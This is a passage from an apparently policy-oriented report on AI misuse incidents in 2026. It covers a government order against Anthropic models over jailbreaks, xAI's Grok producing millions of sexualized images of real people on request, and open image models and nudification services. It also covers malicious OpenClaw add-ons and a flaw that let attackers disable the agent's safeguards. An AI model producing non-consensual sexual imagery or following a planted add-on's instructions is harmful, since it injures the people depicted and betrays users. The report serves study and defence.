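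Some people doubted the government's motives and its legal authority. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Security researcher Peter Girnus said, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order unprecedented because the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

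The outcome of the dispute suggests that a narrower response would have been enough. Fable 5 came back with an improved classifier, which Anthropic could have added without taking the model away from anyone. If officials believed the company was ignoring a serious flaw, a short suspension while it built the classifier would have been reasonable. But a rule based on nationality was poorly suited to that purpose, because it targeted millions of ordinary foreign users and, if Anthropic had been able to enforce it as written, would have let American attackers keep their access.

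Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get past a model's safeguards. They propose to score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But a provider has an interest in giving its own flaws low scores, so someone else would need to check the scores. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks quickly and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

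## Grok's sexualized images and a provider that acted late

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours of the government's order. Elon Musk's company xAI had similar control over its chatbot Grok when users began asking it in December 2025 for sexualized pictures of real people. After the requests rose sharply on 29 December, xAI took ten days to impose a first limit and 16 days to impose a broader one.

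xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok has a public account. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making such a picture used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photo of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, one reply did all of this. That made the abuse much easier, but it also meant that a single corporate group ran every step and could have intervened at any of them.

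### From the first requests to the first limits

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the trend and found a request that Grok had fulfilled on 17 December. By 30 December there were hundreds. Between those dates, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December.

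The timeline below also draws on Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Use of the one-click editing feature takes off |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak; Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate |
| 3 January | Reuters reports a "flood" of nearly nude images of real people; India's IT ministry sends X a notice |
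| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation |
| 8–9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

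Outsiders could see the problem because Grok posted its images publicly. Women complained on X about altered images of themselves, and Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving reports since late 2025. On 5 January, the non-profit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire.

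Early counts were rough. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images, but Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported this as the total for 24 hours, while TechSpot reported it as the number per hour. The hourly figure is probably right, since it comes to about 160,000 a day, which is close to later estimates.

xAI had no need to rely on samples, because every request passed through its own systems. Musk certainly knew about the trend by 1 January, when he responded "Perfect" to a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. That doesn't prove he knew that some of the pictures showed children. But within days X was warning users about illegal content, so the company had recognised the problem almost a week before it imposed the first limit. Most of the delay came after detection.

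### Two estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as photorealistic sexualized images of people. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million such images in 11 days. The Center counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

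The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to depict children, which staff checked by hand. From these, the Center estimated a total of 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the Center's definition of sexualized images includes children in swimwear, so its figure doesn't establish how many were CSAM.

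Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X, so a second estimate from another source is useful. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, used an analytics company's data to count more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

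Nearly all of the gap between the Times's 1.8 million and the Center's 3 million comes from what each counted. The Times left out men and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center included everyone and treated any swimwear as sexualized. The Center's two extra days explain little of the gap, because its total number of images was only 0.2 million larger. At the Times's rate of 41 per cent, the Center would have reported about 1.9 million sexualized images. AI Forensics' results suggest that the Times's rate is plausible. Women made up 81 per cent of the people it found in minimal attire, which works out at roughly 43 per cent of all the images.

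Neither estimate measures consent. The Center did not collect the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had agreed, or whether the original was already sexualized. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The estimates also exclude images made privately in Grok's app or on its website. They therefore can't show how many people Grok's users victimized, but they do show how fast the pictures were appearing.

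The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualized images a day, and the Center estimated 273,000, including about 2,100 that appeared to depict children. At those rates, Grok would have posted 1 to 1.4 million fewer sexualized images, including about 10,600 of apparent children, if X had imposed its first limit at the end of 3 January, the day of the Reuters report, instead of five days later. This estimate probably overstates the effect a little, because requests had already peaked and the limit did not stop paying users.

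### What xAI said and what moved it

In early January, X blamed the users. Its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ireland's communications minister agreed that users were responsible, though other members of his government did not.

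Users did choose the targets, and Techdirt noted in July 2026 that police had since arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. But no company or police force could investigate each of 200,000 pictures a day. A warning about illegal content also did nothing about pictures that were degrading but legal.

BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* reports that Musk accused governments of wanting to suppress free speech, and that xAI answered questions about the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks with "Legacy Media Lies." By 14 January X had changed its tone, declaring "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity and promising to remove such posts. However, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that when Grok generated pictures of real people in bikinis without editing a photo, the new block applied only where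 such pictures were illegal.

The order of events suggests that governments had more influence on X than complaints from the women pictured. X imposed the first limit just as Ofcom's deadline arrived. On 8 January the European Commission had also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and the Indian government had indicated that X's reply did not satisfy it. The broader limit followed within four days of the first national block. Malaysia's regulator had said its block would last until xAI had effective safeguards, which gave the company a direct reason to add some. Three US senators had also written to Apple and Google, asking them to enforce their app stores' rules.

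Timing alone can't show which of these mattered most, and bad publicity grew throughout. Some of the evidence is secret. Ofcom refused a request for the records of its first contact with X because the law forbids it to disclose information it obtains about a business through its regulatory work, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

The first limit may also have benefited xAI. It greatly reduced the number of images, as Conger and colleagues reported, but it gave people who wanted to edit images a reason to subscribe. In an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz argued that xAI had made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

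### What still worked afterwards

After 14 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. X was also slow to remove pictures it had already published. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

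Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on the following months. They used ten accounts created for the study to collect 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. Using an AI model and human annotators, they estimated that about 3 per cent of these contained a non-consensual sexualized picture of a real person. The most common requests were for more revealing clothing, which X claimed to have blocked. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

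The researchers considered the users' requests as well as the pictures, so they came closer to measuring consent than the January estimates had, though they still had to infer it. Only part of the drop from 41 or 65 per cent to 3 per cent reflects the new limits, because the researchers also used a much narrower definition. They found that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, so a brief failure of the filters is unlikely to explain it.

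Later checks found similar problems. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, and that instructions for getting around its restrictions were circulating openly. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). In tests by Reuters, Grok sexualized pictures even after the user said that the person pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These checks show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they failed in ordinary use.

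### The limits of Ofcom's powers

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with one another, to search services and to services that publish pornography. Grok's account on X falls under the Act because other users see its pictures. The Act covers less of what the standalone app does, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. If a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, and that person can't share it with other users of the chatbot, the Act generally covers the picture only if it is pornographic, and then the provider's duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI for the illegal images people made in the app, and could only consider whether the app kept children away from pornography.

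On 6 February, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime in the UK. A person who used the app to make such an image of a colleague could then be prosecuted, but Ofcom still had no power to investigate the app for producing it.

Ofcom could not act quickly against X either. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only after it has issued a provisional decision and given the company a chance to reply. It needs a court order to make internet providers block a site. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety acknowledges that going through the courts is not especially fast, and suggests a new power to require interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). With that power, Ofcom might have been able to order X to suspend image editing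 on 5 January, when it could only ask for an explanation.

### Where the proceedings stand

Ofcom's case against X was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, when the regulator updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice against X. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed an age-check problem that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom staff had tested Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation of X and xAI on 3 February.

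The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not announced a decision by 3 December, when a new ban on "nudification" apps was taking effect and Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the EU can enforce the rules it already has. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item." X may argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle makes a strong case that the reports should have covered it, because Grok was posting the pictures on X itself.

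On 14 January, California's governor asked the state's attorney general to investigate, but Hendrix and Jahangir had found no official response from a US federal regulator by 16 January. By July, several people were suing xAI over the images, and xAI had sued a user. One complaint accuses the company of failing to use the industry's standard safeguards. The courts may take years to decide how much responsibility a provider shares with its users.

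### Why the company had reason to wait

The pictures brought X attention. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that adult content made up well over half of Grok's traffic. xAI would have lost some of that traffic if it had set strict limits, while the people in the pictures bore most of the harm.

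Few people at xAI were in a position to argue for stricter limits. According to Vergnolle, internal documents show that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Weeks before the incident, Musk told staff he was unhappy with restrictions on the image generator, and three members of the safety team left around the same time, CNN reported.

SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million. xAI might have acted sooner if it had expected to pay that much, but in the first week of January the penalties were still uncertain, unlike the traffic.

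Governments could press a single company, which they could not do with open image models, and xAI first limited Grok three to four days after Ofcom made contact. But they had no good substitute for xAI's cooperation. Indonesia could block Grok within its borders, along with every harmless use, but it could not stop someone in another country from asking Grok to undress an Indonesian woman.

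## Open image models and abuse that no single party can stop

Governments could pressure xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in photos. No company has the same control over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone has been able to download since 2022. People have used it to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Separate groups control its training data, its weights, the add-ons that adapt it and the websites that sell access to it. Each group can delete its own copies, but usually not anyone else's.

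### The dataset

Runway, a company in New York, created Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. The model was trained on part of LAION-5B, a dataset that the non-profit LAION assembled from more than 5.8 billion captioned images on the public web. As LAION (2023) pointed out, the dataset holds only links, so anyone training a model had to download the images separately.

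Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He mainly used hashing, which gives each picture a fingerprint that software can compare with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the pictures. To find abuse images that weren't already known, he also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known ones. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

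The true number is uncertain. Thiel's team examined about 32 million entries and thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount," according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION later compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million hashes, mostly from child-protection groups, and found 2,236 matching links. It calls this an upper bound, but hashes can detect only images that somebody has already catalogued. Many of the matching links, however, were probably dead.

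LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as Stanford was about to publish its report. LAION (2024) complained that it heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report. Even if both accounts are right, LAION had far less notice than a software maker normally gets under coordinated disclosure. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021.

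LAION could not recall the copies that other people already had, and more notice would not have changed that. It urged them to delete or clean their copies, and released a cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024, just over eight months after the withdrawal. A published list of the links to abuse images would have helped people find them, so LAION hid those links among tens of millions of others that it removed at the same time. Anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new version without learning which links led to abuse.

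Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. During training, software repeatedly compares a model's output with real images and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The finished model is a file of those weights and no longer uses the dataset. To remove the images' influence, a developer would have to retrain or alter the model and then persuade people to switch to the new version.

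A model that had never seen an abuse image might still produce one by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, recognised this in 2022, writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) Stability therefore removed NSFW images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Some users protested, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, and anyone who disliked the change could keep using version 1.5.

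### The weights

The Stanford report recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and that distribution end "where feasible," according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5 nevertheless stayed on the model hub Hugging Face for another eight months. Users downloaded it more than 6 million times in the final month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

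Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The Spectrum writers had recently asked why the model was still available, and thought their questions had prompted the removal. Either Runway or Hugging Face could have taken the page down in December 2023, so the difficulty of controlling open weights does not explain the eight-month delay.

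By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a volunteer's page on Hugging Face was offering the same model. A stored copy of Hugging Face's listing shows about 2.4 million downloads. Civitai, a hub for image models, also kept version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. It told Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

By early 2025, Hugging Face was recording more than 3 million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a month, about half the rate before Runway's removal. The removal may have caused some of that fall, but many users were also moving to Flux, a newer open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. As with Log4j, automated downloads may inflate these counts.

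Hugging Face could also delete the volunteer's page, which would make the model harder for newcomers to find. Private copies would keep working, and most people who have one will probably keep using it until something better comes along.

### Add-ons that imitate real people

Many users adapt an image model with an add-on, a small file that changes what the model produces. Some imitate an art style, and others a particular person. As Wagner and Cetinic (2025) point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, cleaning a dataset like LAION-5B has little effect on add-ons, because people can make them on home computers from their own small collections of pictures.

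Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how widely available such models were, and did so without generating any images. They counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. They then took 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from two hubs, and judged from names and descriptions which ones imitated real people.

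| Base model and hub | Variants examined | Imitating real people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |

About 96 per cent of the people imitated were women. Some were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic found that about 15 per cent of 221,304 add-ons, or roughly 33,000, carried Civitai's marker for models of real people. That is close to the first team's count, although both counts depend on Civitai's records.

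These are counts of tools, and nobody knows how many sexual images people made with them. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy". That may understate what uploaders intended, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The counts also exclude models shared privately.

On Civitai, the share for Flux was three times that for Stable Diffusion, and uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in the month Flux came out. Runway withdrew the official copy of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 that same month, but people who wanted to imitate someone could now use Flux, a better model.

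Before May 2025, Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its site but did not ban models of real people. It could enforce stricter rules, such as its ban on photorealistic depictions of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make such images. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai also banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes what happened next.

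Civitai had given uploaders a short time to save their work. Hundreds of people used a Discord channel to organise an archive, and by July, about two months after the deletion, they had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. That was a tenth of those deleted, and there may have been other copies elsewhere. The Hugging Face copies had uninformative names, so casual users could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity's name.

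Hugging Face could have found many of the copies too. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the hash of each deleted file, and a hub can check uploads against such a list just as Thiel checked images. The archivists could evade the check by altering each file slightly, but they would have to do that for thousands of files. When Transformer gave Hugging Face the addresses of models that broke its rules, the company removed some but not all of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

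### Nudification services

Nudification sites and apps turn ordinary photos into fake nudes without requiring customers to download a model or know how to run one. Many probably rely on open models, though some sites claim to have operated since 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion was released. When someone runs an open model as a paid service, other companies can interrupt it.

*Indicator* examined 85 nudification sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while Google's sign-in system worked on 53. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites these figures in its map of the companies such sites depend on. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of the sites in August 2024. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to refuse the sellers' business.

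App stores have a harder problem because many of the apps have innocent uses. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). The apps were advertised as harmless fun, so a store that checks only their descriptions will miss them. Its staff would have to test the apps and retest them after updates.

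Hugging Face has a similar problem with Spaces, its service for running models in the cloud. In June 2026, AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven produced a nude image, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that the researchers didn't have to bypass any security. The test was small, but it covered the tools people were most likely to find. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because it can switch off a Space for everyone.

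### The EU ban

The EU's ban on nudification began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) prohibits both using and selling such a system. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

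The EU ban on nudification apps applies both to systems made for this purpose and to providers that don't take reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A ban on only purpose-made systems would have missed the face-swapping apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of a suitable safeguard.

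On the first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online. The tenth, subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Even a perfectly enforced EU block would therefore have affected only about a sixth of their visits, unless it made the sites unprofitable.

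The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) announced that none of the sites tested had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, described the same analysis more cautiously, writing that the sites' safeguards "can't be verified." A site could therefore be online without breaking the ban, although that seems unlikely for businesses whose main product is fake nudes.

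One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites had known since early May that a ban was likely, and most had not left despite the threat of fines. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification tools. It can reach those companies far more easily than an anonymous site outside Europe.

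### Where the images come from

An investigator who finds an abusive image often can't tell whether it came from an open model or a hosted one. Stability AI attaches signed metadata that names the model to images from its API, but its openly released models don't add any. An image without metadata could have come from one of those models, from a hosted service that doesn't label its output, or from a service whose label somebody removed. The investigator therefore doesn't know whether any provider has records that could identify the user.

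This also limits how much child-protection groups' counts can show. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, reported on more than 11,000 AI-generated images that people had posted to one dark-web forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The report covered a single forum three years ago, so it does not indicate the scale of the problem now, and its total does not separate images made with open models from those made with hosted ones.

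Researchers can learn more where users discuss their tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that the Stable Diffusion family and Wan were the main open-source models used there for nudification. The Grok incident suggests that open models may be less dominant elsewhere.

### Whether pressure moves the abuse elsewhere

Supporters of putting pressure on model hubs, payment firms and app stores argue that most people who make these images want something quick and easy, so many will give up if it takes more effort, even though the models still exist. The pressure has changed what companies do. Civitai banned models of real people when payment processors objected. MrDeepfakes, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

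*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether the closure of MrDeepfakes reduced activity elsewhere. The site closed about a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a federal crime. The researchers followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each forum's other pornography sections to predict how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted or requested there if neither event had happened.

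Activity on the three forums never stayed below the predicted level for long, and some of it rose well above. The researchers concluded that the closure and the new law mostly moved activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes had itself grown after Reddit banned a deepfake forum.

The study is good evidence that the two events did not deter people on those forums, but it doesn't show that total activity stayed the same, because the researchers did not subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. On one of the forums, activity began rising before either event, so something else, such as better image models, may explain part of the growth. The data also end before May 2026, when platforms had to start removing reported images within 48 hours. The researchers found no sign that the three forums were removing anything, so the study measured reactions to a threat of enforcement.

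People who moved to another forum were also unusually committed, since they already belonged to a community that made or shared these images. A teenager who finds a nudification app in a store may be easier to deter. But people without technical skills can ask someone else to make the image. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 61 active providers on 4chan who made images for others, encouraged more requests and helped new providers start. If providers use open models on their own computers, app stores cannot stop them.

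Payment firms have less influence over people who don't need their services. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew, and the volunteers who archived its models weren't selling anything. Pressure on intermediaries is still worthwhile, because sites that depend on them receive tens of millions of visits a month. Counting a closed site as a reduction in abuse, though, requires checking where its users went.

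In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues proposed in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU give hosts, domain registrars, payment providers and app stores a duty to look for deepfake abuse. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members connected to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Manipulated images were online for only eight of the 50 at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. A registrar could shut down such a page before anyone used the tool.

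The proposal also calls for the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. That would be difficult to enforce against individuals, and the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law can apply to them, as it now does in the UK, but the police may never find out about an image that someone makes at home and never shares. If the image is shared, the person pictured has to ask each site to take it down, and EU law, unlike the rules in the US and UK, sets no fixed deadline for removal.

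## Malicious add-ons and exposed installations of self-hosted AI agents

When a hub deletes a malicious add-on for an AI agent, the people who already have a copy are usually its victims, and many of them won't know it. This happened to users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Deleted image models pose a different problem, because people who have copies can keep using them to harm others.

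The software engineer Peter Steinberger released the AI agent OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January at Anthropic's request. He changed the name to OpenClaw soon afterwards. Users install it on their own computers or on rented servers, choose the AI model behind it, and give it tasks through messaging apps such as Telegram. It can read email, handle files and run other programs. Steinberger can publish a new version, but he can't change or stop the copies users have installed.

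Users can also install add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, from the public hub ClawHub. Most add-ons are written instructions for the agent. Only about 10 per cent of the 67,453 add-ons in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a dataset from 31 May, included code files.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

On 26 January the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that a poisoned add-on could spread through the hub. MITRE (2026), a US research organization, later included his demonstration in an investigation of OpenClaw. Criminals began uploading their own poisoned add-ons on 27 January, according to the security firm Secure Blink. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Koi then used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit everything on the hub. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons were malicious and that 335 of those came from a single campaign.

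Most of the add-ons posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarizers. Their instructions told the user to install another program first, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

The timeline below also uses the launch date in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* and the later counts in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
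| 27 January | The first malicious add-ons appear |
| 1 February | More than 230 are online across ClawHub and GitHub |
| 1–2 February | Koi's audit finds 341 |
| 2–3 February | Steinberger adds a way for users to report add-ons |
| 7 February | OpenClaw announces that it scans every add-on |
| 16 February | Koi's count reaches 824, on a hub of more than 10,700 |
| 20 April | Researchers take a copy of the hub, then 66,157 add-ons, and later confirm that 627 are malicious |
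| 15 July | Only 23 of the 627 are still identifiable on the hub |

An outsider detected the first campaign after five or six days. Koi gave ClawHub the full list but published no removal dates, so it is uncertain how long containment took. Of the 627 add-ons in the April copy, 604 were gone within 86 days, including all those from the two most prolific publishers. ClawHub may have removed many of them much sooner, and some publishers may have withdrawn their own.

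The malicious share appears to have fallen from 12 per cent in Koi's audit to under 1 per cent in April, but the methods differed. Koi checked every add-on, while the April researchers used software to pick out 2,473 candidates and confirmed 627 of those, so they could have missed others. Bitdefender's early estimate was higher than Koi's, at about 17 per cent of the add-ons it analysed, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

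### What scanning caught

OpenClaw set up the scans with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each add-on and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no verdict, an AI model analyzes what the add-on's instructions and code would do. ClawHub approves add-ons that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily, in case a publisher changes an add-on after approval.

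OpenClaw warned at the launch that this was "not a silver bullet", because an add-on can mislead an agent in plain language without containing any malware. Later results support the warning. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that, in the 31 May data, more than 80 per cent of the add-ons flagged as malicious by any of three scanners were flagged by only one, and all three agreed on 0.69 per cent. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 add-ons, or 38 per cent.

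If ClawHub blocked only the add-ons that all three scanners flagged as malicious, it would let through more than 99 per cent of those flagged by at least one. But acting on any single flag would punish many honest authors. Steinberger wrote that his team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose work the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

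Human review could settle some of these disputes, but there isn't much of it. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 per cent of add-ons had no stars and no comments. The most popular tenth received 47 per cent of all downloads, so reviewing that tenth by hand would protect far more users than a random check of the same size. Reviewers would still have to read more than 6,000 add-ons, and new malicious ones would not be among them at first.

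Checking publishers' names was easier, because a hub can verify who owns a name without having to judge what an add-on might do. On 17 June the firm Manifold Security disclosed that unrelated publishers had released 23 add-ons under names that made them look like OpenClaw's or ClawHub's own, a trick called scope squatting (also covered in Underhill (2026), *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). There was no evidence that the 23 contained malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 add-ons by 19 June, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*.

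### A flaw in the agent itself

Users who installed no add-ons were still at risk from a flaw in OpenClaw's control page, which they open in a web browser. A specially written link could make the page connect to an attacker's server and send it the secret token that proves the user's identity. The attacker could then turn off the agent's safeguards and run commands on the user's computer. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, explains that the attack worked even on installations that could not be reached from the internet, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

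The security firm Ethiack used an automated hacking agent to find the flaw in under two hours. The times below are in UTC and come from *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026).

| Date and time (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports the flaw |
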